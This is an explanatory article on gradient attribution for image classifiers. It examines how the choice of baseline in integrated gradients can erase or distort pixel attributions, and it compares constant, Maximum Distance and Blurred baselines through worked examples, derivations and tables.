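# Maximum Distance and Blurred Baselines for Gradient Attribution, and Whether Any Baseline Is Uninformative

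## Integrated gradients and attributions that disappear at the baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), a method that explains an individual prediction of a neural network by scoring each part of the input by its contribution to the output. IG compares the input with a baseline, a second input that stands in for missing information. The usual baseline for images is all black, which gives every black pixel in the explained image a score of exactly zero, even where black pixels make up the object in question. A white or grey baseline causes the same problem for white or grey pixels. Two proposed fixes, the Maximum Distance baseline and the Blurred baseline, derive their pixel values from the explained image and so carry information about it. Whether any baseline can be free of information is still disputed.

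IG is a feature attribution method. It takes a model f and an input x with features x_1, ..., x_n, and returns one number per feature that estimates how much that feature raised or lowered f(x). In image classification, the features are pixels (strictly, the red, green and blue values of each pixel), and f is usually the network's score for a single class, such as "goldfinch". Users mostly view the numbers as a heat map over the image. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades the eye disease diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists could consult the map in borderline cases. In that setting, it matters whether a blank area on the map means that the network did not use the area or only that the area was dark.

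### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

In a linear model, a feature's coefficient measures its influence on the output. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the gradient at the given input, which measures how the output would respond to a very small change in each feature, such as a pixel.

A network's output can saturate, meaning that it is flat around an input even though the input's features drove the output up. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the output to x, even though the output depends only on x.

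Large networks show the same behaviour. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to their normal appearance while recording the Inception network's score for the top class. The score levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the final conversion to probabilities also levelled off, as did the activity of the intermediate layers, so that conversion does not explain the effect.

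One of their photographs shows how misleading the gradient can then be. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those areas, the researchers blacked them out. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the areas were irrelevant to the label and the gradient had highlighted the wrong pixels.

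### The formula

IG avoids the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the input and x' is the baseline. As α increases from 0 to 1, x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens from black along this line. The partial derivative gives the slope of the output with respect to feature i at each point, and the integral averages those slopes over the line.

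The remaining term, x_i − x'_i, is the difference factor. Feature i changes by exactly this amount as α goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying the slope by that change gives a change in output. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula the same way, into a "Delta" and the accumulated gradients, and notes that the Delta gives more weight to values far from the baseline. This weighting depends only on the input and the baseline, not on the network.

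In the one-variable example, with x = 2 and x' = 0, the blend is 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire output. On a real network, the integral has no simple formula, so software approximates it with a sum over equally spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total.

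### Completeness holds for every baseline

There is a correct total to compare with because IG satisfies a property that its inventors call completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), the change in output from baseline to input. The proof is short. Write g(α) for the output at the blend, so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum over all features of slope times speed, and the speed of feature i along a straight line is the constant x_i − x'_i:

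$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x') by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right-hand side becomes the sum of the attributions. This requires f to be smooth enough along the line, as it is in practice for networks made of the standard components.

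Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output and lets users check the numerical sum. It does not help them choose a baseline, because the proof places no condition on x'. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make this point in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and add that the other formal properties of IG also hold for any baseline.

The baseline affects how IG divides the total among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model f = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG assigns one half to each feature. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and the model and the prediction are the same.

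Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself and not a difference between two predictions. This rule cannot separate (0, 0) from (1, 0) either, because both give an output of exactly zero in the example above. The researchers did not think the rule was sufficient, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and using that picture as a baseline would bring its own content into the explanation. They therefore also ask for "a complete absence of signal", and propose the black image for object recognition. They concede that an image of random noise would also qualify, but prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

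### Zero by construction

If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its difference factor is zero, so its attribution is zero too, however steep the slopes along the line. Nearly equal values have nearly the same effect. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that features close to zero almost vanish from a map made with a zero baseline. We call this effect attribution disappearance.

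Giving a zero score to a feature that matches the baseline breaks none of the axioms behind IG. Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score only when a feature is the sole difference between the input and the baseline and the output changes. A companion axiom requires a zero score for any feature that the model does not use. Nothing guarantees the converse, that a feature with a zero score is unused.

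Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient arrives with a blood sugar level of 0, the model predicts high risk, and a doctor runs IG with the customary all-zeros baseline. IG gives blood sugar an importance of 0, even though a level of 0 would be fatal. The case is artificial, but the assumption that zero means "nothing here" also fails in ordinary data. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) gives the example of a rotation angle in a physics experiment, which can range from −π to π, so an angle of 0 is a specific fact about the set-up.

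In images, the missing scores are visible. Sturmfels and colleagues applied IG to a photograph of a killer whale, using Inception V4, a later network of the same family with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. The network classified the photograph correctly, but the map left the black parts of the animal unmarked. Their article lets readers pick a baseline colour from a picture and watch the pixels of that colour drop out of the map, including those on the main object. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure on black pixels and notes that it affects any constant baseline. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates day from night photographs. Dark pixels are likely to be the main evidence for night, but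 a black baseline gives them no attribution.

The baseline can determine much of a map in advance, and the clearest example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, so with a black baseline nearly 80% of the scores are zero whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that IG maps barely changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, with a rank correlation of almost 1.0 between the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, traced this misleading result to an analysis that ignored the signs of the scores and counted the shared zeros as agreement. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers correlate above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places.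 When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the last layer was random. The weights don't explain even this remaining correlation, since multiplying two random lists by the same image, as the difference factor does with a black baseline, produces a correlation of 0.42.

In their correction, they rebut the claim that IG ignores the network, but they also concede that for most pixels of an MNIST digit the score carries no information about the network. There is evidence that some of those pixels matter. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rescaled the digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes 1, which made their baseline of zero a mid-grey. With this baseline, IG gave high scores to the empty middle of a handwritten 0. Once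 they had overwritten about 20 pixels in order of score, following IG's ranking changed the output more than following that of a rival method that had not marked the middle. The test does not isolate the central pixels, but it fits the natural reading that an empty middle helps identify a 0. With a black baseline, IG would have given every pure black pixel there a score of zero.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied medical images that record pressure in the gullet. Low values in these images are a sign of disease, because they mean that the normal waves of muscle contraction are absent. With a baseline of zeros, the difference factor therefore shrinks just where a useful map would be strongest. Their comparison of all-zeros and all-ones baselines on three kinds of image also shows that no single colour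 is safe for all images. The score below measures how well the map overlaps with a mask of the diseased region, and higher is better.

| Images | All zeros (black) | All ones (white) |
|---|---|---|
| Gullet pressure recordings | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Brain MRI | 0.39 | 0.21 |

On the pressure recordings, a black baseline does slightly better than a white one, which we would not expect if disappearing attributions were the only problem. A likely reason is that a white baseline restores attribution to the dark diseased areas but also gives a large difference factor to every other dark area. Overlap with a mask is also an imperfect measure, because a network may base its prediction on something outside the region that doctors mark.

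### A dark object on a bright background

This can be worked out by hand for a model with two features. Let o be the brightness of an object and b the brightness of its background, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model f = max(0, b − o) detects dark objects by contrast. In the image to be explained, the object is nearly black (o = 0.05) and the background is bright (b = 0.9), so f(x) = 0.85. The model depends equally on both features, since a small increase in b raises the output by that amount, and an equal increase in o lowers it by that amount.

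With a black baseline, o' = b' = 0, the background stays brighter than the object along the whole line from baseline to input, so the slope is −1 for the object and +1 for the background. The object's attribution is (0.05 − 0) × (−1) = −0.05 and the background's is (0.9 − 0) × 1 = 0.90. With a white baseline, o' = b' = 1, the slopes are the same but the distances from baseline to input differ. The object's attribution is then (0.05 − 1) × (−1) = 0.95 and the background's is (0.9 − 1) × 1 = −0.10.

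With the black baseline, the dark object looks almost irrelevant. Its attribution is slightly negative, because brightening it from 0 to 0.05 narrows the contrast. The white baseline gives it an attribution larger than the whole output. In general, a constant baseline of brightness c attributes c − 0.05 to the object and 0.9 − c to the background.

| Constant baseline | Object | Background | Sum |
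|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 (the object's own shade) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 (the background's own shade) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 (white) | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.85 |

Every row satisfies completeness. Every baseline also passes the near-zero rule, because a picture in one shade has no contrast and so gives an output of zero. Mid-grey looks like a fair compromise here only because neither the object nor the background happens to be mid-grey.

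### Missing pixels and missing players

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent IG, regard the zeros as a mathematical property of the method that follows from the choice of baseline, not as a defect. Sturmfels and colleagues explain that the baseline value means a feature is absent, and that nobody would want a map to highlight absent features as important. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this a formal requirement called missingness, which says that an absent feature must receive no attribution. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) motivates the requirement with the example of a failed measurement, since it would be odd to credit the resulting gap in the data with the prediction.

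This is a good reply if the feature really is absent. But a baseline has to be a possible input, so, as Ancona and colleagues point out, a valid input may contain the baseline value. A dead camera sensor and the back of a killer whale can both produce a pixel value of 0, and the formula treats the two alike. Ancona and colleagues still use zero. Many networks give an output near zero for an all-zero input, which in their view makes the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". This argument concerns the output as a whole, though, and the running example shows that it settles little about single pixels.

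The two versions of the missingness requirement differ on this point. Lundberg and Lee attach a list of ones and zeros to the input, one per feature, and require zero attribution only where the entry is 0. A black pixel that the camera recorded would have the entry 1, so the requirement would not restrict its attribution. Sarpong and Commey require zero attribution whenever a feature's value equals its baseline value (x_i = x'_i). IG satisfies this second version, which counts a pixel as missing if its colour matches the baseline's.

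The list of ones and zeros comes from cooperative game theory, where absence has a clear meaning. A cooperative game assigns a value to every possible set of players, called a coalition. A player is either in a coalition or not, and the definition of the game includes the coalition's value without that player. IG also comes from this field. It is the Aumann-Shapley method, which divides the cost of a shared project among its participants according to their demands. The baseline there is zero demand, and a participant who demands nothing counts as absent when the cost is divided.

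A neural network accepts only complete images, and Ancona and colleagues note that it cannot be run with one pixel removed unless it is retrained. To compute the value of a "coalition" of pixels, we therefore have to fill the other positions with something, usually the baseline values. If pixel i has the same value in the image and in the baseline, adding it to any coalition leaves the input unchanged, and so the output too. The Shapley value, the best-known rule for dividing a game's proceeds, gives zero to a player who never contributes, so pixel i gets zero. Replacing IG with a Shapley method that has the same fixed baseline would therefore leave the whale's black pixels at zero. They disappear because the baseline uses a colour to represent absence, not because of IG's gradients or straight-line path.

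Partial presence raises a similar problem. Half of a participant's demand is a meaningful quantity, but the network processes a pixel halfway between black and its recorded value as a darker pixel rather than a partly present one.

Every constant-colour baseline has this problem, because any colour can occur in a photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore looked for baselines that vary from pixel to pixel, including the valid image farthest from the input and a blurred copy of the input.

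## The Maximum Distance baseline and what it reveals about the image

To build the Maximum Distance baseline, Sturmfels and colleagues take the valid image that is farthest from the explained image in L1 distance. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between their values:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

An image is valid if all its values lie in the permitted range, here 0 to 1. It does not have to look like a photograph. Without these limits there would be no farthest image, because any value could move further away.

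Each term of the sum involves a single feature, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. As a baseline value moves from 0 to 1, its distance from x_i is greatest at one of the two ends. That distance is x_i at 0 and 1 − x_i at 1, which gives the rule:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A value of exactly 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1, so the software has to pick one. This tie doesn't occur in ordinary image files, which store whole numbers from 0 to 255, because the midpoint is 127.5. The rule applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Euclidean distance would give the same baseline, since it also grows with each feature's difference separately.

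The difference factor is therefore x_i − 1 for values below 0.5 and x_i for values above it. A black pixel on the killer whale, which has a difference of 0 from a black baseline, now has a difference of −1. The size of the factor is max(x_i, 1 − x_i), which is never less than 0.5, so no feature can lose its attribution by matching the baseline. Only a baseline that changes with the image can guarantee this, because any fixed baseline matches some possible input.

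The guarantee also depends on using the definition from Sturmfels and colleagues, which allows any value in the range. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) and *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) work with tabular data and describe the baseline as the observation farthest from the current one. If that means an actual row of the dataset, the guarantee no longer holds, because the farthest row can still match the input on some features.

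The size of the difference factor also equals 0.5 + |x_i − 0.5|. The second term is its size with a mid-grey baseline, so the Maximum Distance baseline adds 0.5 to every feature's weight, which makes the weights more even. A black value has fifty times the weight of a value of 0.49 with a mid-grey baseline, but about twice the weight with the Maximum Distance baseline. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, noticed many false positives on black and white pixels when running IG with a grey baseline. The Maximum Distance baseline still favours those pixels, but by a factor of two at most.

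### The dark object on a bright background

In the running example (o = 0.05, b = 0.9), the baseline values are o' = 1 and b' = 0. IG now compares a dark object on a bright background with a white object on a black one. At the blend α, the object's brightness is 1 − 0.95α and the background's is 0.9α. The model f = max(0, b − o) responds to the difference:

$$b - o = 0.9\alpha - (1 - 0.95\alpha) = 1.85\alpha - 1$$

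This difference is negative at first, so the output and both slopes are zero. It turns positive at α = 1/1.85, or about 0.54. Over the remaining 0.4595 of the line, the slopes are −1 for the object and +1 for the background, as they were with the constant baselines. The attributions are:

$$\text{object: } (0.05 - 1)(-1)(0.4595) \approx 0.436 \qquad \text{background: } (0.9 - 0)(1)(0.4595) \approx 0.414$$

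The two attributions add up to 0.85, the model's whole output, because its output at the baseline is zero. They are also almost equal, which is consistent with a model that depends equally on both features.

A mid-grey baseline gave a similar split, but the Maximum Distance baseline has an advantage when a feature is close to mid-grey. If the object's brightness is 0.45 instead, the output is 0.45, and a mid-grey baseline attributes only 0.05 of that to the object. The Maximum Distance baseline attributes 0.17 to the object, so the repair works as intended on this model.

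### A negative in eight colours

The baseline is a thresholded negative of the explained image. Dark areas turn white and bright areas turn black, with no shades in between. For a colour image, each of the three channels in a baseline pixel is fully on or fully off, so the pixel can have one of only eight colours, which are black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow.

Suppose a goldfinch with red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) sits in front of leaves with values of (0.3, 0.6, 0.2). In the baseline, the bird becomes pure blue (0, 0, 1) and the leaves become magenta (1, 0, 1). These colours differ only in the red channel, but the bird's outline is still visible. In general, an outline survives only where the object and the background lie on opposite sides of mid-grey in at least one channel. A dark animal at night may therefore be invisible in the baseline, and if every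 value in a photograph is below 0.5, the baseline is a white image.

The Maximum Distance baseline leaks at most three bits per pixel, out of 24 in the original image. A channel value stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 takes eight bits, and the first bit shows whether the value is in the upper or lower half of the range. The baseline preserves only that bit, reversed, for each of the three colour channels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the total leaked is at most 150,528 bits. The true amount is usually smaller, because neighbouring pixels tend to fall in the same half of the range.

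One bit per value is enough to show a shape. MNIST's handwritten digits consist mostly of pure black and near-white pixels, so their baselines are close to exact negatives, and a person could read the digit from the baseline alone. Izzo and colleagues illustrate attribution disappearance with a zero baseline using features that can only be 0 or 1, which record whether something is present. The Maximum Distance baseline avoids this problem by flipping every entry, but flipping them back recovers the complete input.

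The baseline can also contain edges that the photograph lacks. If a clear sky brightens smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6, the baseline changes abruptly from white to black partway across it. A slightly grainy mid-grey wall turns into a scatter of black and white specks.

### Objections to the leakage

Sturmfels and colleagues, who invented the maximum distance baseline, also raised the first objection to it. They write that it "doesn't really represent missingness", because it contains a lot of information about the original image. An explanation that starts from this baseline therefore doesn't compare the prediction with a lack of information. The baseline also doesn't meet Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a baseline have no signal.

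Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, accepts that the Maximum Distance baseline reduces attribution disappearance but argues that a baseline should not depend on the input. Tan says this one retains information about object outlines, boundaries and grey values. Izzo and colleagues similarly object that the baseline is correlated with the data, and conclude that the resulting explanations are incoherent.

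Tan also proposes that leakage could make the explanation less credible, because the more information the baseline already contains about the image, the less is left for IG to accumulate along the path between them. Tan takes the baseline's poor results in ablation tests as confirmation. These tests replace the highest-ranked pixels and measure how the model's prediction changes.

Leakage is not the only possible cause of those results. When Haug and colleagues ran ablation tests on tabular data, baselines of uniform random values often did as badly as the Maximum Distance baseline, although random values carry no information about the explained row. They suggest that this is because both baselines can fall outside the data distribution. The Maximum Distance baseline is particularly likely to be an outlier because it sets every feature to one end of its range.

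The running example also shows that leakage does not always reduce the total attribution that IG distributes. The baseline perfectly preserves the boundary between object and background, yet the attributions still add up to the full 0.85. Leakage affects the total only if the model responds to the leaked information, and this model does not respond to a bright object on a dark background.

### The model's output on the negative

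By completeness, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), and x' is a high-contrast picture that may well contain a recognisable shape. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for image models, a black image meets their rule that a baseline should score near zero, but that finding does not extend to a negative. For example, the negative of a chessboard is another chessboard, and a network that recognises chessboards might give both a high score.

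Suppose the model in the running example instead detects contrast in either direction, so that f = |b − o|. Its output for the explained image is still 0.85, but its output for the Maximum Distance baseline is 1, because a white object on a black background has the greatest possible contrast. The attributions must now add up to 0.85 − 1 = −0.15.

Up to α ≈ 0.54, the object is brighter than the background, so the slope is +1 for the object and −1 for the background. After that, the slopes swap signs. They almost cancel over the whole path, averaging about 0.081 for the object and −0.081 for the background. Multiplying these averages by the difference factors of −0.95 and 0.9 gives the last row of the table.

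| Baseline, with f = \|b − o\| | Object | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Maximum Distance | −0.077 | −0.073 | −0.15 |

Both features look nearly irrelevant and slightly harmful to the prediction, although the output depends only on them. The attributions correctly explain why the image scores 0.15 less than its negative. Few users would be asking about that difference, and they can't tell from a heat map that the attributions explain it rather than the prediction itself.

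If the object is pure black and the background pure white, both attributions are zero, even though both difference factors have the maximum size of 1. The baseline ensures that no difference is zero, but the slopes can still cancel along the line and make an attribution zero.

This cancellation has a general form for images made up only of pure black and pure white pixels. The baseline is then the exact negative, and the blend halfway along the line is a uniform grey image, which we can call g. The first half of the line fades the negative into blank grey and the second half develops the image out of it. Since the contributions of the two halves add up, we get:

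$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \mathrm{IG}_i(x, g) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x', g)$$

The Maximum Distance map is thus the map for the image with a grey baseline, minus the map for its negative with the same baseline. This holds approximately on MNIST digits. Anything that raises the output equally in the image and the negative cancels out of the subtraction. This is the loss that Tan describes, and it occurs only for models that respond to both the image and its negative.

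The Maximum Distance baseline is also less convenient than a black one. The model's output for a black baseline is the same whatever the image, so users need to check it only once for each class. The Maximum Distance baseline changes with the image, so users have to compute f(x') each time to know what the attributions add up to. Two images with the same score can therefore have maps with very different totals, which makes the maps difficult to compare.

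Even a low output on the negative would be weak evidence that the baseline is neutral. An eight-colour negative is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the ordinary photographs the network learned from, so the output there may be a poor guide to the network's normal behaviour. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* argues that attributions become unreliable when the baseline lies far from the data, and that a line that crosses the boundary between two classes more than once can corrupt the accumulated gradients. The paper demonstrates this on synthetic data with a few features and on simulated brain images, so its findings may not transfer fully to large image networks. They still suggest caution about a rule that always picks the farthest valid point.

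### The jump at mid-grey

The threshold also causes a problem for pixels close to it. A pixel with a value of 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a difference factor of −0.51, while a pixel with a value of 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and a difference factor of +0.51. The two shades look almost identical, but if the model's average slope is the same for both, their attributions are equal in size and opposite in sign.

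We can calculate the jump exactly for a linear model. If the model multiplies a pixel's value by a weight w, raising the value from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the output by 0.02w. With any constant baseline, the pixel's attribution also rises by 0.02w. With the Maximum Distance baseline, it rises by 1.02w, from −0.51w to 0.51w, which is about fifty times as much. The extra w comes from the baseline, where the pixel switches from 1 to 0 and lowers f(x') by w. A slight change in exposure could therefore reverse the signs of the attributions across a mid-grey area while the prediction hardly changes. In a deep network, the jump may be larger or smaller, because the integration path starts from a different image and the gradients along it change too.

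Each of these attributions is correct relative to its own baseline value. The darker pixel's score describes the effect of darkening it from white, and the brighter pixel's score describes the effect of brightening it from black. But a single map mixes the two comparisons without marking which baseline value applies to each pixel.

Common ways of drawing the map can hide the jump. Sturmfels and colleagues sum a pixel's attributions over its three colour channels and plot the absolute value. Two neighbouring grey pixels with scores of −0.51 and +0.51 per channel then look the same. The picture is smoother, but it no longer shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

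Adding up the channel attributions can also nearly cancel a pixel's total. Take a teal pixel with values of (0, 0.51, 0.51), and suppose that the average slope s is the same in all three channels. The differences from the baseline are −1, 0.51 and 0.51, so the attributions add up to 0.02s. With a black baseline, they would add up to 1.02s. The guaranteed difference of at least 0.5 applies only to each channel, but users see the pixel's total. Adding up the absolute values of the channel attributions would avoid this cancellation but lose the sign.

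How much the sign matters depends on the application. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* accepts absolute values for general computer vision, where users mainly want to find the important areas, but not for clinical work. Its example is a classifier that separates healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease partly by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Doctors would want the sign to show whether a larger volume points towards health or disease. With the Maximum Distance baseline, two people whose volumes lie just below and just above the middle of the range could get opposite signs, even if the model treats them almost identically.

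### Who proposed it

The literature is inconsistent about where the Maximum Distance baseline comes from, and so is Tan's paper. Tan credits it to Sturmfels and colleagues in the introduction and in the later discussion of its leakage, but credits both it and the Blurred baseline to Qi, Khorram and Li in the review of related work.

The second attribution is unsupported, because the full-length version of the paper by Qi and colleagues contains no baseline chosen for its distance from the input. Their method searches for the smallest area whose removal most reduces a network's score. It needs a baseline with a low score for the class in question, and they list a constant image, random noise and a highly blurred copy of the input as options. They use a blurred image in their own method and a grey one when they run plain IG for comparison.

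Sturmfels and colleagues introduced and named the Maximum Distance baseline in January 2020, calling it an "obvious way" around the blindness of constant baselines. They cited no earlier source for it, although they did cite one for the Blurred baseline. Izzo and colleagues and Haug and colleagues both credit them with it, apparently correctly. But Sturmfels and colleagues did not recommend the baseline, and immediately after introducing it they raised the objection about leakage and turned to a blurred copy of the image as a better way to represent missing information.

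## The Blurred baseline and what survives the blur

Researchers used blur to delete information from images before anyone used it as an IG baseline. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion stops a network from recognising the object. They considered filling the deleted region with an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the region itself.

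Fong and Vedaldi chose blur mainly for its realism. A search for damaging deletions can find patterns that confuse the network without removing the object, and constant colours and noise make this easier because they introduce sharp contrasts. In one photograph of a pole, a search with a constant colour left the pole in place and drew unnatural shapes in the sky, which lowered the network's scores just as well. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes blurring as the approach Fong and Vedaldi recommend. They argue that blur is less likely to add misleading features, but it may still leave some of the real ones in place.

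Sturmfels and colleagues blurred the whole image to make a baseline for IG, because a blurred picture matches people's intuitive idea of missing information. They note that the paper on DeepLIFT, a related attribution method, also suggested a blurred copy as a reference input. The blur has a larger role in IG than in Fong and Vedaldi's original method, where a search returns a mask that marks the important region and the blur only supplies the replacement pixels. In IG, the blurred copy also determines the difference factor, which multiplies every pixel's score.

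### How Gaussian blur works

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve, so nearby pixels count most:

$$x'(u) = \sum_v g_\sigma(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad g_\sigma(d) \approx \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-\lVert d\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here u and v are pixel positions, and the width σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Along any one direction, about 68% of the weight lies within σ of the centre and 95% within 2σ. Fong and Vedaldi used a maximum σ of 10. Sturmfels and colleagues used 20 in their numerical comparison of baselines and called such choices "somewhat arbitrary".

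### The difference factor draws the edges

With a blurred baseline, the difference factor is the image minus its blurred copy. This subtraction is a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes in brightness. The result depends only on the image and σ, so IG multiplies any network's gradients by the same picture of the image's edges.

We can calculate the effect at a long, straight edge between two flat areas whose brightness differs by C. At a distance d from the edge, the size of the difference factor is

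$$|x - x'| = C\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The difference is positive on the bright side and negative on the dark side.

| Distance from the edge | Distance if σ = 20 | Difference factor, as a share of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 pixels | 50% |
| σ | 20 pixels | 16% |
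| 2σ | 40 pixels | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 60 pixels | 0.1% |

Attribution therefore disappears again inside flat regions. A patch of the killer whale's back that is evenly black for 60 pixels in every direction has almost the same value in the image and the baseline, so it gets almost no attribution. The same now happens to an evenly white or grey patch. It also happens to a sky that brightens at a steady rate, because the brighter pixels on one side of each point balance the darker ones on the other, so blurring leaves the point's value unchanged.

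When Sturmfels and colleagues introduced the baseline, they warned of this bias, in which pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less importance than pixels that don't.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021), a paper on baselines made with image generators, shows the bias on a network that separates apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so the researchers expected a good map to highlight the coloured surface. With a blurred baseline, the maps mostly highlighted the outlines, which wrongly suggested that the network relied on shape. The comparison uses example images, and the researchers inferred the network's use of colour from the task. Still, the calculation above predicts an outline for any evenly coloured fruit, so an outline in the map is weak evidence that the network used shape.

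### What the blur leaves in the baseline

An image can be broken down into wave-like patterns of stripes, some broad and some fine. Gaussian blur weakens each pattern without moving it. If a pattern repeats every P pixels, the fraction of its contrast that survives is

$$H(P) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

The difference factor contains the rest, 1 − H(P). For σ = 20, the fractions are:

| Period of the pattern | Left in the baseline | Left in the difference factor |
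|---|---|---|
| 299 pixels | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 pixels | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 pixels | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The first period is the full width of an image prepared for Inception V4, the network that Sturmfels and colleagues used. At that scale, the baseline keeps 92% of the contrast, including most of the difference between a dark animal in one half of the picture and a bright sea in the other. Whatever the blur leaves in the baseline is missing from the difference factor, which causes both leakage and edge bias.

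The Blurred baseline preserves broad areas of colour but loses fine outlines. The Maximum Distance baseline leaks almost the opposite information, since it can preserve a sharp outline but reduces all shading to one bit per value.

The surviving fraction is never exactly zero, so in principle we could undo the blur by dividing each pattern by its fraction. Only rounding destroys information permanently. If we save the blurred image with the usual 256 brightness levels, a blur with σ = 20 reduces even full-contrast stripes with periods below about 38 pixels to less than half a level, and rounding will usually erase them. IG software generally works with 32-bit numbers, which round much more finely, so the limit drops to slightly above 20 pixels. These limits assume an exact Gaussian, while real software cuts off the far ends of the bell curve.

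A network does not normally undo a blur, so detail that could be recovered from the blurred image doesn't necessarily affect the network's output. Broad patterns are a bigger concern in practice, because they survive the blur almost unchanged and the network can respond to them directly.

### No width removes both problems

A larger σ removes more of the image. Reducing the 299-pixel pattern to 1% of its contrast would take a σ of about 144 pixels, almost half the width of the picture. As σ grows without limit, the baseline again approaches a constant colour, the image's mean, and any pixel with that colour gets zero attribution.

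The running example shows what happens as the blur approaches this limit. Suppose the picture is 300 pixels wide, with the dark object (0.05) filling the left half and the bright background (0.9) the right half. The model again detects dark objects by contrast, but now it subtracts the object's average brightness from the background's and returns zero if the result is negative. The output is therefore 0.85, and every pixel within a half affects it equally. The blurring software mirrors the picture at its borders, a common way of handling them.

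| σ in pixels | Output at the baseline | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.760 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.624 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 200 | 0.077 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

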